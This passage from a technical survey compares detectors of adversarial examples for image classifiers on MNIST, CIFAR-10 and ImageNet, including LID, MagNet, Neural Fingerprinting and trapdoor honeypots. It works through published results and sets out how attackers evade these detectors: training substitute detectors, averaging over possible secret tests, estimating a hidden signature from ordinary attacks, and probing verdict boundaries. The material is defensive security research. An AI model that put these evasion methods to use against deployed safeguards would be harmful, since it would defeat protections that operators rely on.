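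Xin Li and Fuxin Li designed the detector that uses principal components of the inner layers. Principal components are the directions in which a set of data varies most. The full detector is a cascade, which accepts an image only if every stage accepts it. Li and Li had reported that the first stage caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives, in tests with an older attack on larger photographs. A cascade works well if each stage almost never rejects an ordinary image, but if each stage independently rejected 37% of them, five stages would reject 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the full cascade rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

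### Why the density test failed on CIFAR-10

If the model labels an image x as t, Feinman and colleagues' density test gives it the score

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²),

where X_t is the set of training images with label t, the sum runs over the images s in X_t, h gives the values in the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A training image at distance σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 2σ contributes only 0.02. The test relies on adversarial examples lying far from real images of the class.

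Carlini and Wagner compared the score of each CIFAR-10 test image with that of its closest adversarial example. The adversarial example scored higher in 80% of cases. In those cases, a threshold high enough to reject the adversarial example would also reject the original image.

The likely reason is that the score depends on the label the model outputs. When an attack makes the model call a truck an airplane, the test compares the altered image with airplanes. The attack changes the label by pushing the inner values towards those of an airplane. But the original photograph may show an unusual truck with few close neighbours among the training images.

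### Neural Fingerprinting against other detectors

Dathathri and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on Neural Fingerprinting and four other detectors. They drew 1,328 unseen test images for each dataset, discarded those the model misclassified, and attacked the rest. Each AUC is computed on the remaining images and an equal number of adversarial versions.

The attacks were FGSM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and two forms of BIM. BIM-a stops as soon as the model gives a wrong label, while BIM-b always takes 50 steps. FGSM and BIM could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The other detectors in the table are LID, the density and dropout tests from Feinman and colleagues, and a combination of those two tests. Dathathri and colleagues trained all four only on FGSM examples.

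| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | BIM-a | BIM-b | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LID | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | Density | 0.818 | 0.667 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 0.272 | 0.123 | 0.066 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| MNIST | Density and dropout | 0.829 | 0.473 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.857 |
| MNIST | Neural Fingerprinting | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
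| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.824 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density | 0.628 | 0.845 | 0.691 | 0.897 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 0.717 | 0.850 | 0.822 | 0.033 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and dropout | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.821 | 0.011 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Fingerprinting | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Neural Fingerprinting has the highest AUC in every column. On CIFAR-10, its average lead over LID is 0.12. Part of that lead arises because LID was trained on only one kind of adversarial example, while Neural Fingerprinting needs none. When LID is trained on the same attack it is tested on, the lead shrinks to 0.08, and LID is slightly ahead on Carlini-Wagner examples, with an AUC of 0.9894 against 0.9887.

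The published AUCs use the number and size of input changes that worked best in a search over many settings, which could make the method look better than it is. The effect is probably small, because the mean AUC stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 for every attack with 32 randomly drawn sets of fingerprints on CIFAR-10. The method also reached AUCs of at least 0.997 on larger photographs from 20 classes and 0.981 on CIFAR-10 against the Wasserstein attack, which can shift and distort an image.

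The density test's AUC of 0.908 against Carlini-Wagner is surprising, because Carlini and Wagner found that this test could not work on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues had obtained a similar AUC, 0.914, with a different, less accurate network and a σ tuned for the dataset. They also passed the score to logistic regression, which can learn to treat either high or low densities as suspicious. Neither group ran the comparison that would show which difference matters.

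On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector trained on FGSM examples has an AUC of 0.822 on BIM-a and 0.033 on BIM-b, although the two attacks differ only in when they stop. An AUC that close to zero means the detector almost always scores the ordinary image as more suspicious than the adversarial one. Ma and colleagues, who saw the same reversal, suggest that 50 steps carry the image so far past the boundary between labels that switching off units hardly changes the model's answer, which makes the image look unusually safe. When they trained the detector on BIM-b examples instead, its AUC was 0.973. The score still separated the two groups, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector had learned from FGSM.

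An attack's strength against the classifier does not reliably predict how easily a detector will catch it. FGSM is the weakest of the five attacks, but LID had its lowest AUC on CIFAR-10 against it. Carlini-Wagner, which makes the smallest changes, was the hardest attack for Neural Fingerprinting to detect. Dathathri and colleagues found that the AUC against this attack fell by about 4 to 8 percentage points when they made the test's secret input changes ten times larger. They suspect that larger changes make the test less sensitive to small manipulations.

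### High-confidence examples and LID

The confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack is a number, κ. If Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i and t is the target, the attack's misclassification term is

ℓ(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

At κ = 0, the attack stops raising the target's logit once it reaches the next highest, so the model gives the two labels almost equal probability. At κ = 10, the attack continues until the target's logit leads by 10, which makes the target about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. An attacker who knows nothing about a detector may still raise κ to make the attack more reliable.

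Ma and colleagues left variations in confidence to future work. Lu and colleagues then tested LID on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset at five values of κ. They also used EAD, a generalisation of the Carlini-Wagner attack that penalises the sum of all pixel changes as well as the L2 distance. For every row of CIFAR-10 results below, they trained LID on the same attack, at the same confidence, as in the test.

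| κ | AUC, Carlini-Wagner | Caught, Carlini-Wagner | AUC, EAD | Caught, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 0.822 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 0.923 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 0.871 | 47% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 0.829 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 0.829 | 41% |

The 89% in the first row is for Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, the combination of attack and confidence most favourable to the detector. A paper that tested only that combination would have missed the lower detection rates. Lu and colleagues do not give the false positive rate at which they measured detection, but the AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, also fall for Carlini-Wagner as κ rises.

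Training on more varied examples did not help. When Lu and colleagues trained LID on all five confidence levels together, it caught only 45% of the Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0 and between 42% and 44% at the other levels.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got a more extreme result in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They used Ma and colleagues' LID detector, trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, and a second one that they trained on FGSM examples. They then made high-confidence examples for the original classifier, ignoring the detector and changing no pixel by more than 0.015, or about four grey levels in 255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and LID accepted 97% of the adversarial examples, compared with 98% of the unmodified images. The paper's summary table gives an accuracy of 5% with changes of up to 0.031, but either result would mean that the detector gave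 almost no protection.

LID did better in Lu and colleagues' tests, probably because they trained it on examples with the same confidence as those it had to detect. The two groups also measured the size of changes differently. The result undermines the idea that high local dimensionality is a property of all adversarial examples, since some attacks produce it and others don't. It does not refute a claim of security, because Ma and colleagues did not intend LID as a defence.

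High-confidence adversarial examples can require larger changes to the input. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, a blurring defence corrected 80% of low-confidence examples, and an attacker had to make changes about three times as large to produce high-confidence examples that survived it. Against LID, changes too small for most people to notice were enough.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons also show that a detector's performance depends on the attack. *KoALA* (2025) tests two older detectors on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel. Feature Squeezing, which compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying an image, caught few FGSM or Carlini-Wagner examples. MagNet, which relies on autoencoders, did poorly on projected gradient descent instead. Either detector could look like the better one if a paper reported only the attacks that detector catches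 well.

*FeatureLens* (2025) compares its detector with two others on four sources of adversarial images. The other two worked reasonably well on FGSM, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner, but much less well on DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial images, even though an attacker who uses it gets no benefit from the weights. Its images already exist, so they are not tailored to the classifier under test.

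Both comparisons come from groups with a new detector to promote, which also chose the attacks. Their evidence that older detectors are inconsistent is more convincing than their evidence that the new ones are consistent, because someone else may later find an attack that the new detectors miss.

One response is to test a detector on attacks that it did not see in training. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on projected gradient descent and tests it on four other attacks. The detector still separates adversarial from ordinary images well. Another response is to train without adversarial examples, as *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) does. Its detector uses one score that measures how badly small networks, trained on ordinary images, reconstruct the classifier's inner layers from its last one,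 and another that measures how much the output changes when the image is slightly transformed.

Yun and colleagues convert each score to a scale on which ordinary images follow a normal distribution, then square the two values and add them. Scores at the 99.9th and 0.1th percentiles become about 3.1 and −3.1, so each adds about 9.5 to the total. The detector therefore treats unusually low scores as suspicious too, which could help with the kind of reversal that defeated the dropout detector on BIM-b.

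Researchers must also decide how to combine results from several attacks. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack for each image and averaging over the images. Suppose a detector catches one attack on half the images and a second attack on the other half. It catches 50% of each, but one of the two gets through on every image, so their method gives a detection rate of 0%. That rate is appropriate for an attacker who can tell which version will pass. An unaware attacker can't tell and has no reason to try, so the more relevant number is the lowest detection rate for any single attack, which is 50% here.

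Some recent papers, including that of Yun and colleagues, report adaptive attacks alongside the standard ones. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and notes that adaptive attacks often defeat methods that had seemed robust.

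## Attackers who know the method but not its parameters

A method-aware attacker knows how a detection test works but not its trained parameters, secret random values or threshold. They can still prepare by building an imitation of the test or by looking for an input that most versions of it would accept.

### Attacking a test without seeing it

Suppose a test with parameters ω gives each input a suspicion score s_ω(x) and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold τ. The attacker follows the published method to train a substitute test, with parameters ω̂ and threshold τ̂, and searches for the x′ that minimises

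‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′) + d · max(s_ω̂(x′) − τ̂, 0).

The first two terms are the Carlini-Wagner objective for attacking the classifier, and a partial-whitebox attacker computes them from the real weights. The third term, scaled by the constant d, is positive while the substitute rejects x′ and zero once the substitute accepts it.

This formula does not use the defender's parameters. The attack works if x′ transfers, meaning that the real test accepts it too. An attacker can improve the odds by making τ̂ stricter than the real threshold is likely to be, which leaves a margin for differences between the substitute and the real test.

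An input tuned to one substitute may exploit a quirk that the real test doesn't share. To avoid this, the attacker can replace the last term with an average over many tests:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′) + d · E_ω[max(s_ω(x′) − τ, 0)].

Here E_ω is the average over the tests the defender might be using, weighted by their probability. The attacker estimates it by drawing or training several tests. Dathathri and colleagues used an attack of this kind, called expectation over transformation, against Neural Fingerprinting.

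Whether averaging helps depends on how much the possible tests agree. For example, a test might measure one number v and accept the input if v is within 1 of a secret value. If the secret always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, an attacker who aims for 5 passes every possible test. But if the secret is equally likely to be 5 or −5, minimizing the average squared distance from it gives v = 0, which both tests reject. The attacker would do better to aim for 5 and pass half the time.

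### Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge experiments

Carlini and Wagner simulated an attacker who knows the method but not its parameters by splitting the training data between defender and attacker. The attacker used its share to train an imitation of the defender's system, attacked the imitation with full access, and sent the resulting images to the real system. The figures below all appear to be for MNIST.

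| Detector | What the attacker built | Success rate | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier (Grosse) | A combined network, from half the data | 98% | 5.3 |
| Network that reads inner layers (Metzen) | A detector, from half the data | 84%, or 98% with high confidence | 28% larger for the 98% |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | A density estimate, from 5% of the data | Same as with full knowledge | 3.81, same as with full knowledge |
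| Dropout (Feinman) | A classifier, from other data | 90%, or 98% with a larger change | 3.68, or 4.23 |

The attacker in the first row also lacked the classifier's weights, so that result needs a baseline. Carlini and Wagner ran the same transfer attack between two undefended classifiers, and it also succeeded 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.1. The extra class therefore made the attacker's change only 4% larger. Lacking the weights had a much larger effect, since an attacker who had the weights of an undefended classifier needed a change of only 2.05.

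The clearest partial-whitebox result comes from Carlini and Wagner's test of Metzen and colleagues' detector, because they specify that the attacker knew the classifier and lacked only the detector. At low confidence, 84% of the images that fooled the attacker's own detector also fooled the defender's. At high confidence, which required a larger change to the images, this rose to 98%, and the images still looked like the originals.

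For the density test, the defender kept 95% of the training images and gave the attacker the other 5%. The attack worked just as well as before. Even with full access, Carlini and Wagner had computed the density from a random sample of only 100 training images, so which images they used evidently mattered little.

Dropout is a different case because its random values are new on every run, so Carlini and Wagner had already built averaging into their white-box attack. They made K copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and minimised

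Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′),

where ℓⱼ is the attack's usual misclassification term for copy j. If all the copies give the target label, another random draw probably will too, and the test will see no disagreement. This fooled the detector 98% of the time, but the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where it remained invisible.

An image that fools one network despite random changes to that network also tends to fool another network trained for the same task, so when the trained weights were also hidden, the attacker had to change the image only 15% more. The detector's protection came from randomness that no one could know in advance. Carlini and Wagner count the small difference in the detector's favour, because attacking it with full knowledge was almost as hard as attacking it without the weights. Of the ten schemes, it was the only one they did not consider completely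 broken.

In these experiments, the attacker had data as good as the defender's. That is realistic for a public dataset, but an attacker who has to collect their own images might build a worse imitation. The exact success rates on MNIST may also not hold for other images.

### MagNet

MagNet (Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, 2017) was designed for an attacker who knows the method. (This is not the Meng behind ATHENA.) It is added to an existing classifier without changing it. It uses autoencoders trained only on ordinary images, so they should reproduce ordinary images well and adversarial ones badly.

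MagNet uses autoencoders in two ways. A detector rejects an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction, or if the classifier's output probabilities for the two differ too much. If the image passes, a reformer replaces it with its reconstruction, which the classifier then labels. The detectors are meant to catch large changes, and the reformer to undo small ones.

Meng assumed throughout that the attacker has the classifier. An attacker who also has the autoencoders can attack the whole system as one larger network. When Meng tried this against a reformer known to the attacker, every adversarial example succeeded. Meng doubted that any defence could withstand such an attacker and turned to a "graybox" attacker, who knows the defence's structure, training set and training procedure, but not its parameters.

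Meng proposed training many autoencoders and picking detectors and reformers from them at random for each session, or even for each image. The idea came from cryptography, which uses randomness to make secrets hard to find. If the attacker can't predict the choice, and if an image that fools one autoencoder rarely fools another, the attacker has to fool all of them at once.

To make the autoencoders differ, Meng trained them together with the loss

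Σᵢ MSE(x, AEᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(AEᵢ(x), A(x)),

where AEᵢ(x) is the reconstruction by autoencoder i, A(x) is the average of all the reconstructions, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two images. The first sum rewards accurate reconstructions and the second rewards disagreement. A larger α gives more variety but worse reconstructions.

The experiment tested only part of this design. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack handles one network at a time, so Meng removed the detectors and picked the reformer at random from eight autoencoders. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was almost zero when the attacker had targeted the autoencoder in use, and between 90% and 94% when they had targeted a different one. When the autoencoder was picked at random, accuracy was about 81%.

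That last figure follows from the other two. An attacker who targets one of eight autoencoders picks the right one an eighth of the time, and seven-eighths of about 92.5% is 81%. Adding more autoencoders would raise the accuracy further against this attacker. But Meng argued that the attacker would have to fool every autoencoder at once and would find this hard, and the experiment did not test an attacker who tried to do so.

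About six months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did try, without access to the defender's autoencoders. The defender had 16. The attacker trained 32 others and searched for the image that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′).

Both ℓ_c and ℓ_d are sums over the attacker's own autoencoders. ℓ_c measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label after each reformer processes x′, and ℓ_d measures how far x′ exceeds each detector's threshold. The attack combines the two approaches by building substitutes and then averaging over them. The attacker's thresholds were stricter than the defender's.

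| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Average L2 change, no defence | Average L2 change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

These are changes 37% and 50% larger than before, which Carlini and Wagner consider slight. Unlike Meng's experiment, theirs included the detectors.

The two sets of results are compatible. Meng's adversarial examples only just fooled one autoencoder, so even a small difference in the next one made them fail. An image that has to get past 32 autoencoders can't depend on the quirks of any one, so it probably exploits what they have in common. Carlini and Wagner do not mention the term that rewards disagreement, and they had to rebuild the CIFAR-10 version from its description. A set of autoencoders that varied more in ways that matter to the attacker might therefore have been harder to fool.

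Some attackers don't need a substitute. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) made adversarial examples for the undefended classifier with an attack that penalises the sum of all pixel changes. These examples easily got past MagNet on both datasets, although MagNet had resisted high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples under the same conditions.

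Carlini and Wagner advise researchers who claim security against this kind of attacker to build a copy of the defence and attack the copy. An attacker who doesn't know the exact parameters isn't limited to images made for an unprotected model.

### A random secret that leaked through the model

The attackers imitated parts of these tests that came from training on ordinary data. A defender might hope to do better with values chosen at random. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) does this with "trapdoors" or "honeypots", which are weaknesses the defender deliberately trains into the model.

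For each label, the defender chooses a faint random pattern Δ, such as five small squares at random places in the image, and trains the model to give that label to any image containing the pattern. An attacker who follows the gradient towards the label should then find this easy route before any natural weakness. The defender records the pattern's signature,

S = E[g(x + Δ)],

which is the average, over many images x, of the model's inner values g when the pattern is present. The test rejects an input if its inner values point in nearly the same direction as S.

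Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights but not the detector or the training data, and that the defender can replace the trapdoors if they leak. Against standard attacks, the detector caught more than 94% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%. They also considered an attacker who further trains a copy of the model to remove the trapdoors, but adversarial examples made on that copy did not transfer to the original.

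Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, found a simpler way to replace the missing secret. The defence works because ordinary attacks produce inner values close to S. An attacker can therefore run an ordinary attack A on many images and average the results:

Ŝ = E[g(A(x))].

The attacker then uses this estimate in place of S in an attack that fools the model while avoiding the signature. With the real signature, the attack lowered the AUC to 0.02, far below chance. Carlini reports that the defence also fails when the attacker has only the estimate, but gives no separate AUC for that case.

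Carlini tested an early version of the trapdoor defense. Shan and colleagues added more randomness and more layers to the version they published, but acknowledge that attacks developed with an outside collaborator weaken trapdoors. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues later attacked a version that ignores a random selection of neurons when it compares signatures. All their targeted attacks succeeded at a detector false positive rate of 5%. They had full access to the detector, so it remains unclear how well the amended version works when its random choices stay hidden.

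### Neural Fingerprinting with hidden fingerprints

The best result for secrecy comes from Neural Fingerprinting, which also trains random values into the model. Dathathri and colleagues gave the attacker the weights and the distribution of the fingerprints, and drew both the input changes Δx and the expected output changes Δy at random. The attacker minimised

L_adv(x′) + γ · E[L_fp(x′)],

where L_adv is low when the model gives a wrong label, L_fp is the squared mismatch between the model's responses and a set of fingerprints, and γ sets the balance. The average runs over all the fingerprints that the defender might have drawn. At each step, the attacker drew a new set and used the rebalanced attack that had worked with full knowledge.

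| What the attacker had besides the weights | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Only the distribution of the fingerprints | 1.0000 |
| The exact Δy and the distribution of Δx | 0.9985 |
| All the fingerprints | About 0.5 |

The fall from nearly 1 to about 0.5 shows that this attack's success depended on whether the attacker knew the fingerprints, and not just on the difficulty of the optimisation. The gap between attackers with and without the secret is larger for this detector than for any other in this section.

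The attacker in the middle row knows Δy but not Δx. With 30 input changes, as in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Δy contains 3,000 numbers and Δx contains 92,160, so this attacker still lacks about 97% of the secret values.

The first two rows each rest on 100 test images. If an attack fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be around 3%, which would matter to a service that allows repeated attempts. The defence's designers also ran these tests themselves. Meng's favourable result for MagNet had the same limitation, and the first attempt by outsiders overturned it, so an independent replication would add a lot to the evidence here.

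There is a more serious problem with the attack itself. Write F for the change in the model's output when someone adds Δx to the altered image. The average mismatch for one fingerprint is then

E‖F − Δy‖² = E‖F‖² + E‖Δy‖² − 2 · E[F · Δy].

In the first row, the attacker draws every entry of Δy between −0.5 and 0.5, independently of Δx. The entries average zero, so the last term vanishes, and the middle term is constant. The attacker can therefore reduce only E‖F‖², the model's average response to small random changes. Reducing it does not move the model towards the particular responses that the real fingerprints require, and may move it away from them.

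Knowing Δy barely helps. The attacker is as likely to draw an input change as its opposite, and when the changes are tiny, the two responses nearly cancel, so the average F is close to zero and the last term almost vanishes again. As with the secret that was either 5 or −5, the attacker learns little about any one test from the average over all possible tests. The experiment is good evidence that this averaging attack fails, but an attacker with the weights has other options.

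One of those options is to attack substitute models that have their own fingerprints, which lowered the AUC to 0.947 even for an attacker without the weights. A partial-whitebox attacker can therefore lower the AUC below 1.0000, although the two experiments may have used different kinds of fingerprints.

### Why some tests are easier to imitate

The difference seems to depend on whether a newly built test would work on the same model. Anyone who trains new autoencoders for MagNet gets a working test, because the new autoencoders learn to reconstruct the same kind of images as the defender's. A new inner-layer detector or a density estimate from other images also works. Training pushes all of these towards the same results on ordinary inputs, and their results on adversarial inputs were similar enough for attacks to transfer.

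The defender trained the model to respond correctly to one stored set of fingerprints, so ordinary images would almost certainly fail a test that used another set on the same weights. An attacker therefore can't make a useful substitute by drawing new random fingerprints, and retraining the model to fit new ones produces a different model.

Choosing a test's parameters at random helps the defender only if the possible tests disagree about the images an attacker would submit. MagNet's random choice doesn't meet this condition, because the same image can fool the autoencoders it chooses among. The parameter values must also be hard to recover from anything else the attacker has. The honeypot defence failed on this point because its model steered ordinary attacks towards the secret signature.

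Neural Fingerprinting could have a similar weakness, since its weights also depend on its secret. An attacker with the weights and a collection of real images can check any guess at a fingerprint. If the guess is right, the input change should alter the model's output strongly and in nearly the same way for all images of one class. The attacker could use gradients to search for such input changes without contacting the defender's server. This search would test the secret more directly than averaging over fingerprints that the model never learned. Dathathri and colleagues discuss guessing fingerprints by brute force but do not report trying a gradient search, which might fail because each input change has thousands of values.

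## Can a secret test protect like a secret key?

Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, holds that an encryption system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to defences against adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defender can hide the algorithm, but accept that the defender may hide a small amount of information.

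A defender with a private detection test could argue that its hidden values are such a key. The attacker may have the weights and know the method, just as a codebreaker may know the cipher, but can't tell which inputs the test will accept. The argument has four premises:

- There are too many possible tests for an attacker to search.
- An input that passes one possible test rarely passes another.
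- Neither the model's weights nor the test's verdicts reveal which test is in use.
- The defender can replace the test if it leaks.

Carlini and colleagues state similar requirements for any secret in a defence. The defender must be able to generate a new one efficiently, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Random values drawn anew for each input meet these requirements, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

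### Counting the possible tests

Dathathri and colleagues argue that an attacker can't find the secret of Neural Fingerprinting by trial and error. They consider a simplified case in which the attacker lacks only the expected output changes, and every entry in those changes is +1 or −1. With N input changes and K classes, the output changes for one class contain NK signs, so there are 2^(NK) combinations. For N = K = 10, that is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer testing a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

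But a large number of keys is not enough to make a cipher secure. In a newspaper cryptogram, each letter stands for another letter, which allows 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, keys. People still solve these puzzles by hand because they can guess a few letters at a time and check whether the result looks like English.

An attacker can get past a secret test without learning what it is, because they need only one adversarial example that the test accepts, and many possible tests may accept the same one. If the test accepts one in 1,000 of the attacker's candidates, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average, whether the defender chose the test from two possibilities or from 2^100.

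Dathathri and colleagues also tested whether blind search could find inputs that the detector accepts. They drew 500,000 random points around each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.25. For 47 of the images, at least one point fooled the model. But even the fooling points that best matched the fingerprints had losses roughly ten times those of most ordinary images. A million points around each of 100 MNIST images gave a similar result.

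The rebalanced attack, which used the fingerprints, found accepted adversarial examples much closer to the originals, with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel. Such examples are apparently too rare for random search to find, but an attacker can find them by following a gradient. The defender therefore has to keep the attacker from getting a useful gradient, and a large number of possible fingerprints doesn't guarantee that.

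### A fixed test and a new test for each input

*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Haim Fisher, Moni Shahar and Yehezkel Resheff, 2024) gives the example of a fixed test that catches 99.9% of adversarial examples. It still misses about one in every 1,000, and an attacker with a copy of the test can pick those out before submitting anything.

Without a copy of the test, the attacker has the same three good candidates but doesn't know which they are. A candidate picked at random has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the attacker submits the candidates one by one, it takes about 750 uploads on average to get one accepted. That image will then pass every time, because the test never changes.

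Fisher and colleagues propose drawing a new test from a large bank for each input, as P-RAID does, so an image that passed once may fail the next time. This helps less if the tests tend to miss the same images.

The table shows the chance that the attacker's first submission passes. The tests in each bank catch 99.9% of the 3,000 candidates on average, but the banks differ in how the misses are spread.

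| Which candidates the tests miss | Fixed test, attacker has no tests | Fixed test, attacker has a copy | New test each time, attacker has the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each candidate passes 0.1% of the tests, independently | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Six candidates pass half of the tests each, the rest pass none | 0.1% | 98% | 50% |
| Three candidates pass every test, the rest pass none | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

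The middle column gives the chance that at least one candidate passes the fixed test, which is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ in the first row. In the last column, the attacker runs every test in the bank on every candidate and submits the one that passes the most tests. All three banks have the same average detection rate, so a paper that proposes random tests also needs to report how often the same image passes many of them. MagNet was probably close to the bottom row, since images that got past the attacker's autoencoders nearly always got past the defender's too.

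The last column also applies to a hidden fixed test if the attacker can build similar tests from the published method. The first submission has the same chance of passing whether the defender drew the test last year or a moment ago. After that, the designs differ, and fresh draws are sometimes worse. A fixed test that rejects an image will always reject it, but fresh draws let the attacker try the same image again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, so the defender also needs to limit attempts.

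### A bank of random detectors

Fisher and colleagues build their bank from random sets of 50 neurons in the model's last few layers. They also call these sets fingerprints, though they are unrelated to the input changes in Neural Fingerprinting. A set's value for an image is the average activation of its neurons.

To make a bank for the label "toucan", they run the model on real toucans and on other images that an attack has made the model label as toucans. For each random set of neurons, they compute Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average values divided by their standard deviation, and keep the set if d is large enough. When a new image arrives, the system draws fingerprints from the bank for the label the model gives it. It accepts the image if

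Σᵢ log P_clean(Fᵢ(x)) − Σᵢ log P_attack(Fᵢ(x)) > log α,

where Fᵢ(x) is the value of fingerprint i, the two probabilities come from normal distributions fitted to the real and attacked images, and α sets the false positive rate.

Combining many weak fingerprints can produce a strong test. If a fingerprint's values on clean and adversarial inputs follow normal distributions with averages one standard deviation apart, a single fingerprint catches 9% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1%, while twenty independent ones together catch 98%.

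With 20 fingerprints per class, the detector caught between 96.5% and 98.7% of adversarial examples at that false positive rate. The tests used two networks and two attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacks, an iterated form of FGSM and projected gradient descent, targeted only the classifier. Fisher and colleagues designed the bank for an attacker who knows everything about it, but they report no adaptive attack. They also used the best 20 of 100,000 sampled fingerprints. Sets drawn afresh for each image would probably contain weaker fingerprints, and they report no results for such sets.

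They expect fingerprints that share few neurons to be nearly independent, but do not measure how often the same image passes different sets. Separate neurons can respond to an image in similar ways. An attacker could also try to alter a photo of a truck until all the activations in the last few layers match those of a real toucan. Every fingerprint would then have a normal value for a toucan, no matter which ones the system drew. It would take experiments to find out whether a small change to the image can achieve this, but a larger bank would not make it harder.

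### What the weights reveal

In Neural Fingerprinting, the defender trains the fingerprints into the weights, which the attacker has. Dathathri and colleagues conjecture that recovering the fingerprints is "exponentially hard" for models in general, but leave a full proof to future research.

Their simplified case shows why the proof matters. The attacker knows each input change Δxᵢ and lacks only the expected output changes Δyᵢⱼ. For a real image x of class j, training pushes the model towards

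φ(x + Δxᵢ) − φ(x) ≈ Δyᵢⱼ.

The attacker can estimate the right side by computing the left side. With ten input changes, this takes 11 runs of the model for each class instead of a search through 2^100 combinations. The better the model has learned the fingerprints, the more accurate the estimate.

Most of the protection must therefore come from hiding the input changes. An attacker who doesn't know them can't use this shortcut without first finding them through a gradient search.

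Even if a model's weights contain enough information to determine a secret, recovering it may still be hard. In RSA encryption, the public key includes the product of two secret prime numbers. The product determines the primes, but when they are large, nobody knows how to find them fast enough with ordinary computers. Cryptographers trust RSA because many people have worked on this problem for decades without solving it. The conjecture about fingerprints has had no comparable scrutiny.

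The honeypot detector leaked its secret more directly. Shan and colleagues offer a proof that their trapdoors steer attacks towards inputs whose inner values closely resemble the trapdoors' own. This resemblance makes the attacks easy to detect, but in the partial break of 2020 it also let Carlini estimate the secret signature of an early version from ordinary attacks. The defender could not have stopped this leak without weakening detection.

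### What the verdicts reveal

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so an attacker needs at least 100 verdicts to identify one of 2^100 equally likely tests. Reaching this minimum would require inputs that each have an even chance of passing. If the test rejects 999 of every 1,000 inputs, a verdict carries only about 0.011 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 8,800 verdicts, which is still far fewer than 2^100 guesses.

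An attacker can learn more from each verdict by choosing inputs near the boundary of what the test accepts. They take an ordinary image that passes and an adversarial version that fails, submit the image halfway between them, and keep halving the interval between a passing image and a failing one. After ten verdicts, they have located a point on the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two original images.

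The model's weights make this search more useful. The attacker can compute where the model's label changes along the same line without querying the server. If the test starts rejecting images only after that point, the images in between fool the model and pass the test. If it starts rejecting them earlier, the attacker has learned something about the test's boundary and can try another direction.

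Fresh random tests make each verdict less reliable, but the attacker can submit the same image several times to estimate how often it passes. A service can slow all of these methods by limiting uploads or delaying its verdicts.

### Secret-key transformations

Some defences use an explicit key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, put a secret transformation in front of the classifier. In their experiments, it rearranges the pixels in a secret order, and the defender trains the classifier on images rearranged the same way. This defence relies on the same kind of secret as a secret detection test, but it isn't a detection test because it labels every image and rejects none.

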